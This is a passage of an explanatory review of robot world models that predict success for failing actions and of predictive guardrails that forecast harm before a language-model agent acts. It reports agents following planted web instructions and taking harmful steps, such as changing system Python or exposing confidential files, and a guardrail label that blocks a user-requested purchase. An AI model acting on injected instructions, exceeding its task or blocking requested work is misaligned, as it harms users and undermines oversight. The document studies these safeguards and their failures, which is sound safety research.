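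Even with so many collisions, safe steps far outnumber unsafe ones, and Latyshev and colleagues found that this imbalance made costs slower to learn. If one step in a thousand is unsafe, a model that always predicts a cost of zero is right 99.9% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues correct for this in their failure classifier by averaging its errors on safe and unsafe images separately, then adding the two averages. With 9,990 safe images and 10 unsafe ones, each unsafe image counts 999 times as much as a safe one. This weighting stops the classifier from ignoring failures, but it cannot teach the classifier about a kind of failure that none of the 10 unsafe images shows.

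Designers can also make the cost forecast pessimistic. LAMBDA does this by using a range of plausible world models and favoring the predictions with higher costs. SPOWL averages the estimates of several networks that predict future cost, because taking the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations and taking the highest made the agent too cautious to perform well.

Training a robot's filter may require someone to cause accidents on purpose. The Skittles filter learned from 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 in which a person deliberately spilled the candy. The Jenga filter learned from 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. In the block-pulling task, a filter trained only on successes, which relied on uncertainty alone, failed 28% of the time, compared with 20% for UNISafe.

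Missing experience can also make a model overestimate danger. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a simulated car's world model on recordings without any right turns, its filter wrongly classified a situation as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

Failures are also necessary for checking a filter. Mootz and colleagues use a standard statistical method that sets the filter's threshold from the scores of known unsafe actions it has not trained on. To guarantee that the filter accepts an unsafe action with a probability of at most δ, the method needs at least this many of them:

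n ≥ 1/δ − 1

A 5% guarantee takes 19 recorded unsafe actions, and a 1% guarantee takes 99. The guarantee holds only if future dangers resemble the recorded ones. Engineers can let a robot spill candy 99 times to collect these recordings, but they can't do the same with crushed hands. For the worst accidents, they have to use staged or simulated failures, or do without examples. Many robot world models learn mostly from recordings of people doing the task correctly.

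## Robot world models that show success when the action fails

A world model trained mostly on well-executed tasks has had few examples of failure to learn from. If a robot carrying a cup to a shelf plans to open its hand halfway there, the model may still show the cup reaching the shelf. In a world model, *optimism bias* means showing success for an action that fails. It removes the benefit of simulating first, because the simulation gives the planner no reason to reject a bad action. Tests from 2026 found the problem in many current models. They also suggest that the name is partly misleading, since some of these models predict nearly the same outcome whatever the robot does.

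### Video models that take actions as input

The models in these tests predict the future as video. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Prophet, which takes a camera image and the robot's next 20 movements as input. Seven numbers describe each gripper movement: three for change in position, three for rotation and one for how far the gripper is open. Prophet starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the image and the movements, until 20 new frames remain. The last frame becomes the starting image for the next 20 movements. Other models take a written instruction instead of numbers, such as a sentence about putting an apple in a crate.

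Standard measures of picture quality can miss a wrong outcome. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the robot's movements should have closed a drawer. Prophet's video showed the drawer closing, while a rival model's video left it partly open but scored almost as well on picture quality.

### Six ways to spoil an action

*MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests world models at three levels. The lowest, physics adherence, checks whether objects keep their shape and identity and whether they fall and slide as real ones do. Many models do poorly even at this level. People graded 89 videos of falling objects from one large model, and no video received the top grade. The middle level, action following, checks whether the video shows the robot doing the task it was given.

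The highest level tests for optimism bias. It starts with a sequence of commands that works and spoils it in one of six ways, keeping the starting image the same:

| Intended failure | Change to the commands |
|---|---|
| Weak grip | Halve the hand commands from 40% of the way through |
| Early release | Cut the hand commands to 2% of their size between 40% and 80% |
| Slip while carrying | Run the hand a quarter of the episode ahead of the arm |
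| Shaking on contact | Add three cycles of wobble to both arms between 25% and 70% |
| Tilted wrist | Offset the wrist joints by 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) between 15% and 85% |
| Overshoot | Enlarge the left arm's movement by 30% between 10% and 75% |

For models that take text, the researchers described the failure in words. One prompt has a robot trying to pick up an apple with only 0.1 newtons of grip force. They define the two main quantities like this:

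optimism bias = share of failing actions for which the model predicts success

failure preservation = 1 − optimism bias

A model that shows 80 of 100 failing actions succeeding has an optimism bias of 80% and a failure preservation of 20%.

### Twelve configurations

The researchers tested 12 configurations of models from several companies and research groups. Models with "GR1" in their names had further training on recordings of the GR-1, a humanoid robot. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B). Task completion is the share of videos that show the task done when the action is good.

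| Model | Input | Task completion | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 58.0 | 87.2 |
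| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| WanX | Text | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100.0 | 35.9 |

A model that does very well with good actions can still do badly with spoiled ones. Kling showed the task completed every time it should have been, but when the action should have failed, it showed the failure only about a third of the time. Further training on the GR-1 raised the smaller DreamDojo's task completion from 14% to 92%, but the share of failures it preserved fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger DreamDojo improved just as much at normal tasks, while its failure preservation stayed at 12.8%. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on mostly successful recordings teaches a model to show normal tasks without teaching it what failure looks like.

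These percentages probably rest on few videos. All but one of the preservation scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 comparisons per model. The smaller DreamDojo would then have dropped from 19 preserved failures to 9.

The models that take text preserved an average of 52% of failures, compared with 22% for those that take commands. Their task was easier in one respect, because the prompt stated what would go wrong, while the other models had to predict it from joint positions. The same Cosmos model preserved twice as many failures with text as with commands. But stating the failure doesn't always help. In another part of the test, Wan 2.2 was given a prompt describing a robot that tried to lift a milk carton and failed, and it showed the robot lifting the carton cleanly.

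### What counts as optimistic

The scoring does not quite match the definition, because it doesn't require judging whether the task succeeded. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, compares seven late frames of the spoiled rollout with the same frames of the unspoiled one. If the rollouts look alike in most of these frames, the pair counts as optimistic.

A model can therefore count as optimistic even when it shows failure both times. Before further training, the larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of tasks with good actions, yet about 87% of its spoiled rollouts counted as optimistic. If it did about as well in both parts of the test, most of those pairs must show the same unsuccessful outcome twice, which is insensitivity to the action rather than optimism.

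A good preservation score can also be misleading. Wan 2.1 has by far the best score, but in one of its examples the task fails even with the good action. Yang and colleagues warn that low bias in such a case reflects the model's inability to show the task succeeding. Happy Horse's score is probably too high because, in a check against human labels, the judge recognized only a third of the Happy Horse videos that people had labeled as biased.

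Yang and colleagues also assume that every spoiled action would fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the same six kinds of spoiled action at several strengths in LIBERO, a simulator where a robot arm handles household objects. Of 1,680 spoiled sequences, 1,196 still completed the task. A real arm moved a cup in all ten trials despite a tilted wrist. A weaker grip may still hold an apple, in which case a model that shows the apple reaching the crate is right. Some of the forecasts labeled "optimistic" in MiraBench may therefore be correct, but we can't tell how many of its spoiled actions would really have failed, because the two studies used different robots and strengths.

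MiraBench is therefore good evidence that many video models respond too little to changes in the action, but weaker evidence about how often they wrongly predict success.

### Training data that hide the effect of the action

Collectors of robot data usually filter out failed attempts or never record them. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the rest learns what usually follows a *scene* and only weakly adjusts this for the action:

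probability of a future ∝ (how often it follows this scene) × (how well it fits this action)

Suppose that in the training data success follows a certain scene 50 times as often as failure. The robot now plans to let go early, and the model has learned that this makes failure five times as likely relative to success. The odds of success in the forecast are:

50 × 1/5 = 10 to 1

The model shows success about 91% of the time. It has learned something about letting go, but too little to outweigh the scene.

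Xu and colleagues make a related argument that holds however many failures the data contain. If every scene in the data comes with only one action, a model can ignore actions and still fit the data perfectly well, because the scene already determines the outcome. To prove this, they take any predictor that uses both the scene and the action, and replace the action with the one that always accompanies that scene. The resulting predictor uses only the scene and makes exactly the same errors on the data.

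This changes once the data contain a success and a failure from the same starting point. A common training penalty for a forecast is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what really happened. For one such pair, the penalties are:

ignores the action, predicts a 90% chance of success both times: −ln(0.9) − ln(0.1) = 2.41

ignores the action, predicts 50% both times: −ln(0.5) − ln(0.5) = 1.39

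uses the action, predicts 90% for the good one and 10% for the bad one: −ln(0.9) − ln(0.9) = 0.21

A model that ignores the action can do no better than 1.39, so training now favors a model that uses the action. The argument shows that one-action data allow a model to ignore actions, not that real models do. Real models might still learn about an action from similar scenes in which the robot did something else.

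This resembles the unrepresentative memories that Gilbert and Wilson count among the sources of human error, but the bias is in the opposite direction. The subway passengers remembered unusually bad experiences of missing a train, while robot recordings leave out failures, so a world model predicts a better result for the next grasp than the robot will get.

The remedies also differ. A passenger also remembers ordinary missed trains and may recall one if asked for several. A world model can't recover failures that its training never included, so somebody has to supply them. Penalizing uncertain forecasts may not help if several models trained on the same successes agree.

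### Repair by running the alternatives

Xu and colleagues did this with a method they call CureWM. They started with Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts a robot's next actions, the images that will follow and a value for how well the task will go. They took successful demonstrations from LIBERO's Goal tasks, left the beginning of each one unchanged and spoiled the rest to varying degrees. Running every version in the simulator produced 242 failures and 580 successes, counting a few duplicates. They added these to the 2,000 official recordings and trained the model further, without changing its design or training objective.

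They tested the result on spoiled actions that the training had not included, using three measures:

- Optimism is the share of failing actions to which the model gives a value above 0.5.
- Discrimination (AUROC) is the chance that a random successful action gets a higher value than a random failing one. Guessing gives 0.5.
- False alarms are the share of successful actions that get a value of 0.5 or less.

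The comparison model had the same amount of further training, but only on the official recordings. The arrows lead from that model to the repaired one:

| Test tasks | Optimism | Discrimination | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
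| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

The improvement is large on the Goal tasks, the only ones with spoiled examples in training. If a robot treated every value of 0.5 or less as a warning, the unrepaired model would flag 99 of the 484 failures and raise 371 false alarms. Just 21% of its warnings would be right, which is worse than warning at random, since 29% of the actions failed. The repaired model would flag 338 failures, and 43% of its warnings would be right, but a robot that skipped every action flagged would still give up about 454 that would have worked.

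The 30% figure is also the best of four attempts. When Xu and colleagues repeated the repair, optimism on the Goal tasks ranged from 30% to 43%, averaging 38%.

A shortage of failures can't fully explain why the original model did so badly, because the official recordings already included 300 failed attempts. Showing the model those failures more often left optimism at 78%. In a further comparison, the researchers added either 140 new failures by the robot's own control program or 140 failures from spoiled demonstrations. They measured the gap between the average values of successful and failing actions that began in the same way:

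| Failures added | Average value, successful actions | Average value, failing actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.597 | 0.594 | 0.003 |
| The robot's own | 0.559 | 0.545 | 0.014 |
| From spoiled demonstrations | 0.587 | 0.463 | 0.124 |

Training on the robot's own failures lowered the model's values for successful and failed actions alike, whereas training on spoiled demonstrations lowered them mainly for failed actions, as expected from the argument about shared starting points. But the comparison favors the spoiled demonstrations, because the researchers had spoiled the test actions in the same ways. When they left one kind of spoiling out of the training, the model's forecasts for that kind improved only sometimes. Without tilted wrists in training, the rate of overly optimistic forecasts about tilted wrists fell from 83% to 75% in one group of failures but rose from 58% to 70%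 in another. A repaired model may therefore still fail to predict kinds of accident that were left out of its training.

More accurate forecasts have not yet made these robots more successful. Using the model to choose the best of several proposed actions had no statistically significant benefit. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, one version of the repair reduced the robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. The same network predicts outcomes and chooses actions, so training it on failed attempts partly taught it to repeat them. When the researchers stopped it from learning actions from the failures, it opened the drawer 20 times.

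### Low optimism without accuracy

On the LIBERO-10 tasks, the model was no better than guessing at telling successful actions from failing ones, before or after the repair. It gave a high value to only 2.5% of failing actions, but it also gave a low value to 99% of successful ones, so measuring optimism alone would have missed the problem.

The way the model learned its values may partly explain this. In training, a successful attempt does not always count as 1. Its value shrinks by 1% for every step that remains:

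value of a successful attempt = 0.99^(steps remaining)

With 69 steps to go, this value has fallen to 0.5. LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks, so a low value early in an attempt may only mean that many steps remain. Xu and colleagues therefore do not treat the value as a probability of success, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 suits some tasks better than others. A better threshold could reduce the false alarms on LIBERO-10, but it could not help the model distinguish successful actions from failing ones.

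Training can also make a model pessimistic in a way that looks like a repair. In one experiment, the researchers labeled all the spoiled demonstrations as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures it had trained on, the resulting model was less optimistic than the properly repaired one (10% compared with 17%). But it gave successful actions an average value of only 0.15, and its optimism on new failures was 58%, almost twice the repaired model's.

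### Hope or blindness

Xu and colleagues use the term *failure insensitivity* for a world model's inability to tell actions that succeed from actions that fail in the same situation. It can occur with or without optimism. Imagine three models that value actions like this:

| Model | Successful actions | Failing actions | Optimism | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% | 0.5 |
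| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100% | 1.0 |

A and C are equally optimistic, but only C is useful to a planner. Raising C's threshold to 0.75 would remove all its errors, and a planner that picks the action with the highest value would choose correctly without any threshold. No threshold can help A, because it doesn't distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail. B has the same problem, although its predictions are less optimistic.

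On the Goal tasks, the unrepaired Cosmos Policy resembled A. It gave successful actions an average value of 0.605 and failing ones 0.602, whereas even a hopeful forecaster would expect less from a bad action than from a good one. Xu and colleagues found the same problem in a version of the model for a two-armed robot called ALOHA. When they froze the robot's movements, played them backward or opened both grippers, the predicted value changed by less than 0.01. They did not run these altered movements, but if the predicted value depended on the actions, it should have changed more when the robot stopped moving.

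The unrepaired model could still predict some failures, though. Its discrimination was 0.88 for overshooting arms, which the repair did not improve, and 0.45 for weak grips, which the repair raised to 0.86. Perhaps an overshoot is easier to predict because the arm visibly leaves its usual path. A hand with a weak grip moves almost normally, so predicting its failure requires information about how much force the object needs.

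A video model called Ctrl-World, which the researchers tested with a real arm moving a cup, was closer to C. They compared the last predicted image with photographs of a real failure and a real success:

score = distance from the failure − distance from the success

A positive score means the forecast looks more like success. In the first of two tests, a model trained only on successes in that scene had a positive score for all 15 failing actions. Its average score was +0.184 for failing actions and +0.249 for successful ones, so its forecasts leaned toward success but still scored lower on average when the action failed. Its discrimination was 0.65 and 0.70 in the two tests. After the repair, the average in the first test fell to −0.027 for failing actions and fell slightly, to +0.224, for successful ones. Across both tests, the number of failing actions with a positive score fell from 27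 of 30 to 10.

The score overstates how often the forecasts show success. Three people judged the forecast videos for the same 15 failing actions without knowing which model had made each one. For a model that had been through only the first stage of training on the scene, they saw success in 8 videos, while the score indicated 13. After the repair, they saw success in none, while the score indicated 6.

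"Optimism" thus covers at least two faults. A model that predicts success too often can still help a planner choose the better of two actions, as long as its predictions depend on the action. A model that ignores the action can't help with that choice, even if it predicts a low chance of success.

### Realistic failures from a model trained on successes

Zhang and colleagues trained Prophet further on BRIDGE, a large collection of recordings of a real robot arm, using only successful demonstrations. The model still generated realistic failures, in which the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it. This seems to contradict the explanation that world models show success when the action fails because their training data contains mostly successes.

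These failures should be the easiest to predict. If the commands stop the arm 5 centimeters from a spoon, a model that moves the arm as commanded will show it missing the spoon, even if the model's training data included no misses. A weak grip is harder to predict because the arm goes to the right place and only the object behaves differently. Zhang and colleagues' other examples include missed grasps in LIBERO, but for at least some of their LIBERO experiments they had also trained Prophet on attempts by a robot's control program, which may have included failures.

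Prophet's earlier training also included much more than BRIDGE, covering more than 31 million sampled sequences from many robots. Some came from collections in which people played with objects without a fixed task. Such recordings show different actions in similar scenes, which a model needs, according to Xu and colleagues' argument. Further training on successes might then weaken what Prophet learned from these recordings without erasing it, as seems to have happened in the smaller DreamDojo model.

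There is indirect evidence that Prophet's failures are informative. Zhang and colleagues used its rollouts to train robot control programs by trial and error. A separate model judged whether each rollout succeeded, and the training compared rollouts within a group:

learning signal = (reward − group average) ÷ spread of the rewards in the group

Training in the BRIDGE version raised the average success rates of three programs in a separate simulator from 23% to 41%, from 39% to 51%, and from 25% to 31%. Prophet must therefore have distinguished good actions from bad ones at least some of the time. If it had shown success for every action, every reward would have been 1, none would have differed from the average, and the programs would have learned nothing.

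That is compatible with a strong optimism bias. A model that shows success for half of all failed actions still produces enough failures for a program to learn from, but a robot that relied on it to check a single dangerous movement would get no warning half the times the movement would fail. Zhang and colleagues show selected examples of simulated failures and do not report how often Prophet shows success for an action that really fails.

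## Language-model agents that forecast harm before each action

A robot whose world model shows success for every action gets no warning before a failure. Language-model agents, which edit files, send messages and run programs, can get warnings in words because a language model can describe an action's likely consequences. A *predictive guardrail* forecasts the consequences of an agent's proposed action and warns about the action or blocks it. Several research groups published such guardrails in 2026 and reported that they greatly reduced harm. Later tests were less favorable, partly because the forecasts miss many risks and partly because agents often use the forecasts poorly.

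### Checking a report before publication

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, give the example of an agent that has to publish a report of overall figures. The draft still contains private names, which the rules forbid it to release. A predictive guardrail would handle this in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, which is to publish the draft.
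2. A world model reads the task, the history so far, the safety rules and the proposed action. It forecasts that publishing will disclose the names. The world model is usually a language model, and can be a second copy of the one that runs the agent.
3. The guardrail compares the predicted risk with a threshold. If the risk is low enough, the agent publishes the draft. If not, the draft stays private, and the agent receives the forecast with advice to remove the names.
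4. The agent proposes a revised draft, and the guardrail makes a new forecast, since the agent may have overlooked a name.

Other guardrails judge an action without forecasting its consequences. The one in *AgentDoG2* (2026), for instance, uses the task history and the proposed action. It could catch the names too, because they are already in the draft. A forecast should be more useful when nothing in the action itself looks wrong.

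### Harms that appear later

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) observed an agent try to change a computer's main version of Python while setting up a programming project. The change looks harmless and gets the project running, but it can break other programs that depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the whole system. Deleting old logs can also cause harm that appears only later, when an auditor needs them.

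*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to update a computer's graphics driver so that it can train a model. The agent had earlier set up lighting software on the same computer, and that software works only with the old driver. To detect that the update would stop the lighting software from working, a guardrail has to connect the update with the earlier work.

Harm can also build up over several ordinary steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link that exposes confidential data. A guardrail that keeps a record of the earlier steps could stop the last one without forecasting far ahead. The Python upgrade is harder to guard against because the guardrail must act before there is any sign of damage.

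*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) predicts the next screen before each tap by a phone agent, because a single tap can buy something or delete data. It describes the screen in words, since generating an image would take much more computation and add little to a judgment about safety. The guardrail raised one agent's combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.191 to 0.596, but it also screens the user's instructions, so the forecasts may not account for the whole gain. One of its training examples labels a tap on the checkout button as unsafe even though the user had asked the agent to buy a T-shirt, so the guardrail could learn to block purchases that users request.

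*PASTABench* (2026) marks two moments in each test run: the first visible sign of risk and the point where continuing would cause irreversible harm. A good guardrail steps in between them, so stopping too early is a mistake, as is stopping too late. *SafeMCP* (2026) tries to act early by withholding tools that it predicts would lead to an unsafe state.

### Results for SafePred and DreamGuard

SafePred uses a language model to forecast the next screen an action would produce and the action's long-term effect on the task. It does not simulate each later step, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable on a changing computer screen. The model lists the rules the action would break, and a formula converts the list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent revises its overall plan as well as the action.

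Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o on two sets of tasks. OS-Harm consists of tasks on a desktop computer, and WASP of website tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions. They compared it with HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current situation:

| Tasks | Guardrail | Followed the safety rules | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | None | 87.0% | 22.0% |
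| OS-Harm | HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% |
| OS-Harm | SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP | None | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| WASP | HarmonyGuard | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| WASP | SafePred | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The agent became safer and completed more tasks, perhaps because SafePred's advice kept it from following the planted instructions. On OS-Harm, the agent with SafePred used 1.9 times as many tokens as an unguarded agent and took about three times as long.

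There is much less evidence on delayed harm. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks, and the unguarded agent already followed the rules in 41 of them. With SafePred, it followed them in all 44. A general safety prompt also prevented every violation, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks. Chen and colleagues report that SafePred's agent completed 35.0% of the 44, but their other figures imply that it completed 11, or 25%, since it completed 35 of all 100 tasks and 24 of the 56 with short-term risks. That is one more than the unguarded agent completed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests contain few delayed harms.

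DreamGuard is much faster because it does not write its forecasts out. A small neural network keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the task so far, predicts how the proposed action will change it, and estimates two risks. One is the risk that the action itself causes harm, and the other is the risk that the run is heading toward harm. DreamGuard tracks the second with a running average and an average over the last few steps, then combines all three numbers. Leaving out the weights, the rule is:

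combined risk = 1 − (1 − immediate risk) × (1 − running average) × (1 − recent average)

If the three numbers are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.56. Several weak signs can together trigger a warning that none would trigger alone.

Each DreamGuard check averaged 25 milliseconds, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, and DreamGuard had trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On ASSE-Security, which it had not trained on and where most hazards are immediate, it stepped in early in 34.8% of unsafe runs.

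Lin and colleagues also ran a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1. The results included:

| Guardrail | Safe results in 48 unsafe cases | Useful results in 52 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

SafePred did much worse here than in its developers' tests, which used a different agent and different tasks. DreamGuard did best, but TS-Guard, which mainly judges the current step, came within three cases of it. That difference is too small to show that forecasting helped.

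### Optional and binding forecasts

Guardrails differ in many ways besides the forecast, so comparing whole guardrails cannot show what the forecast contributes. Zhao and colleagues instead tested the same agents under three conditions. In the first, the agent got no forecast, and in the second, it could ask for one but was free to ignore it. In the third, the guardrail used the forecast to check each eligible action and blocked those it judged too risky. In the main tests, the same language model ran the agent and made the forecasts.

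One test environment was HarnessAudit, a set of digital work tasks with rules about which tools, files and information an agent may use. The first number in each pair is the safety score and the second is the completion score, both out of 100:

| Agent | No forecast | Optional forecast | Binding forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
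| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Binding forecasts made all four agents safer, by 3 to 10 points. They hardly affected Gemini's completion score but lowered GLM's by 8 points and GPT's by 5. Optional forecasts made two agents slightly safer and the other two slightly less safe.

The other environment was IS-Bench, which consists of simulated household chores. Here the first number is the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the chore and the researchers could confirm that it did so safely. The second is the percentage in which it completed the chore at all:

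| Agent | No forecast | Optional forecast | Binding forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 / 77.6 | 24.2 / 77.6 | 22.4 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 / 96.2 | 20.0 / 96.8 | 33.0 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 / 98.7 | 28.9 / 96.6 | 21.2 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 / 97.5 | 22.0 / 95.0 | 26.0 / 94.0 |

Only Gemini clearly benefited from binding forecasts, and some of these differences may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast when forecasts were optional, yet its safe completions fell from 27.5% to 22.0%. Chance, or being told that forecasts were available, must have caused that drop, so the smaller drops for Qwen and GPT under binding forecasts are weak evidence of an effect.

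Qwen's gain on HarnessAudit is more convincing. Its safety score without forecasts varied only from 76.8 to 78.8 over three sets of runs, and binding forecasts raised it to 85.1. When Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the forecasts for Qwen, the score rose by only 3 to 4 points.

Binding forecasts also increased the average number of tokens used per task. On HarnessAudit, the average rose from about 135,000 to 850,000, or 6.3 times the baseline. On IS-Bench, it rose from about 45,000 to 141,000, or 3.2 times. Each check sends much of the history and the rules to the model again, and each blocked action leads to a revision and another check.

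### Agents that rarely ask

The optional forecasts had little effect partly because the agents seldom requested them. The agents requested at least one forecast in 25% to 47% of runs on HarnessAudit and in 0% to 16% of runs on IS-Bench. After a forecast on HarnessAudit, they changed their next action about nine times in ten. But Zhao and colleagues recorded changes from an unsafe action to a safe one at a rate of at most 20%, and recorded none for GPT-5.6-Terra.

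Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found the same reluctance when the simulator was perfect. They gave nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families games, navigation tasks and robot tasks. Before acting, an agent could try a move in an exact copy of its environment, so the simulator could not mislead it. Some of the results were:

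| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |

Using the simulator more did not solve the problem. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every task and performed worse than when it had no simulator. When agents had to simulate before acting, average performance fell on all four kinds of task. Agents often simulated repeatedly without making progress. Success was lower when agents called the simulator more often, although difficult tasks could cause both.

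Agents also tended to simulate only the option they already favored. Qian and colleagues saw this most clearly in questions about images, where a video model served as the simulator. An agent with a wrong first guess could request a simulation based on that guess and become more confident in it. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing the results. For example, the agent with the unfinished report could simulate both publishing it now and publishing it after removing the names.

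These were older models, and the study measured success rather than harm. The exceptions included a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, where access to the simulator raised GPT-5's success rate from 77% to 89%.

### High accuracy and missed risks

A binding guardrail does not depend on the agent to ask for a forecast, but it can still fail if the forecast is wrong. Accuracy is a poor measure of this because most actions are safe. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of them risky, and a predictor flags 20 of the risky ones and nothing else. It is right about those 20 and about all 950 safe actions:

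accuracy = (20 + 950) ÷ 1,000 = 97%

*Risk recall* is the share of truly risky actions that a predictor flags as risky:

risk recall = 20 ÷ 50 = 40%

The predictor is 97% accurate but misses 30 of the 50 dangers.

A less accurate predictor can give better protection. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, and one predictor flags 20 of them and no safe actions. Its accuracy is 97%, but its recall is only 40%. A second predictor flags 45 of the risky actions but also 100 safe ones, which lowers accuracy to 89.5% and raises recall to 90%. If a missed danger is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the weighted total of errors is 30 × 20 = 600 for the first predictor and 5 × 20 + 100 = 200 for the second.

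Zhao and colleagues tested seven models' forecasts on recorded runs and found that forecasts with fairly high accuracy often had low risk recall. The models forecast the risk of the current action and of later ones, up to the sixth action on HarnessAudit and the third on IS-Bench. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Qwen3.5-27B's recall on HarnessAudit was lower for every later action than for the first, whichever rules and forecasting method it used. But recall stayed comparatively steady for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model made to simulate agents' environments, when it judged later actions directly.

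Actions further ahead are harder to forecast because the model has to predict what the agent will do as well as the consequences. Errors can also compound when the model forecasts one step at a time. With the full rules available, Qwen3.5-27B judged the sixth action more accurately when it forecast each step in turn than when it judged that action directly, but it caught fewer risks.

The scoring is stricter than a guardrail needs. If a model forecasts that the agent will publish the names in its third action, but the agent does so in its fourth, the forecast counts as a false alarm for the third and a miss for the fourth. An early warning would still be useful in practice, and the guardrail could check again just before publication. A later check would be too late for the Python upgrade, because the current action does the damage even though the consequences come later.

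A predictor that reliably distinguishes successful runs from failed ones can still make an agent perform worse by interrupting it. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* describes a language model that predicts whether an agent will fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it intervened, one agent's performance fell by 26 percentage points, while another's barely changed.

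For example, suppose an agent would succeed at 80 of 100 tasks, and the predictor flags 18 of the 20 runs that would fail and 8 of the 80 that would succeed. If interrupting the flagged runs rescues 2 of the 18 but spoils 4 of the 8, the agent ends up with 78 successes. The predictor was right about 90 of the 100 tasks, but the agent did worse because it could rarely use a warning to fix the problem.

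### What happens when the forecast is wrong on purpose

If a guardrail works because of what its forecasts contain, spoiling the forecasts should make it less safe. Zhao and colleagues tried this with binding forecasts on HarnessAudit. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B:

| Forecast | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
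| Inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

When irrelevant text replaced the explanation, the agent might read that its workspace contains several folders instead of learning that its draft contains private names. Safety did not fall, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the gains need not come from using the forecast's content. But they kept the forecast's judgment of whether the action was risky, and only replaced the explanation and removed the advice and numerical score. The guardrail could therefore still block actions for the right reason. The result shows that Qwen did not need the explanation to stay safe, not that the forecast was useless. Completion fell by 10.5 points, presumably because an agent that doesn't know why its draft was unacceptable has trouble fixing it.

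The effect also depended on the agent. Like Qwen, GLM-5.3-Flash became safer but completed fewer tasks when it got irrelevant text, while Gemini-3.7-Flash became less safe and also completed fewer tasks.

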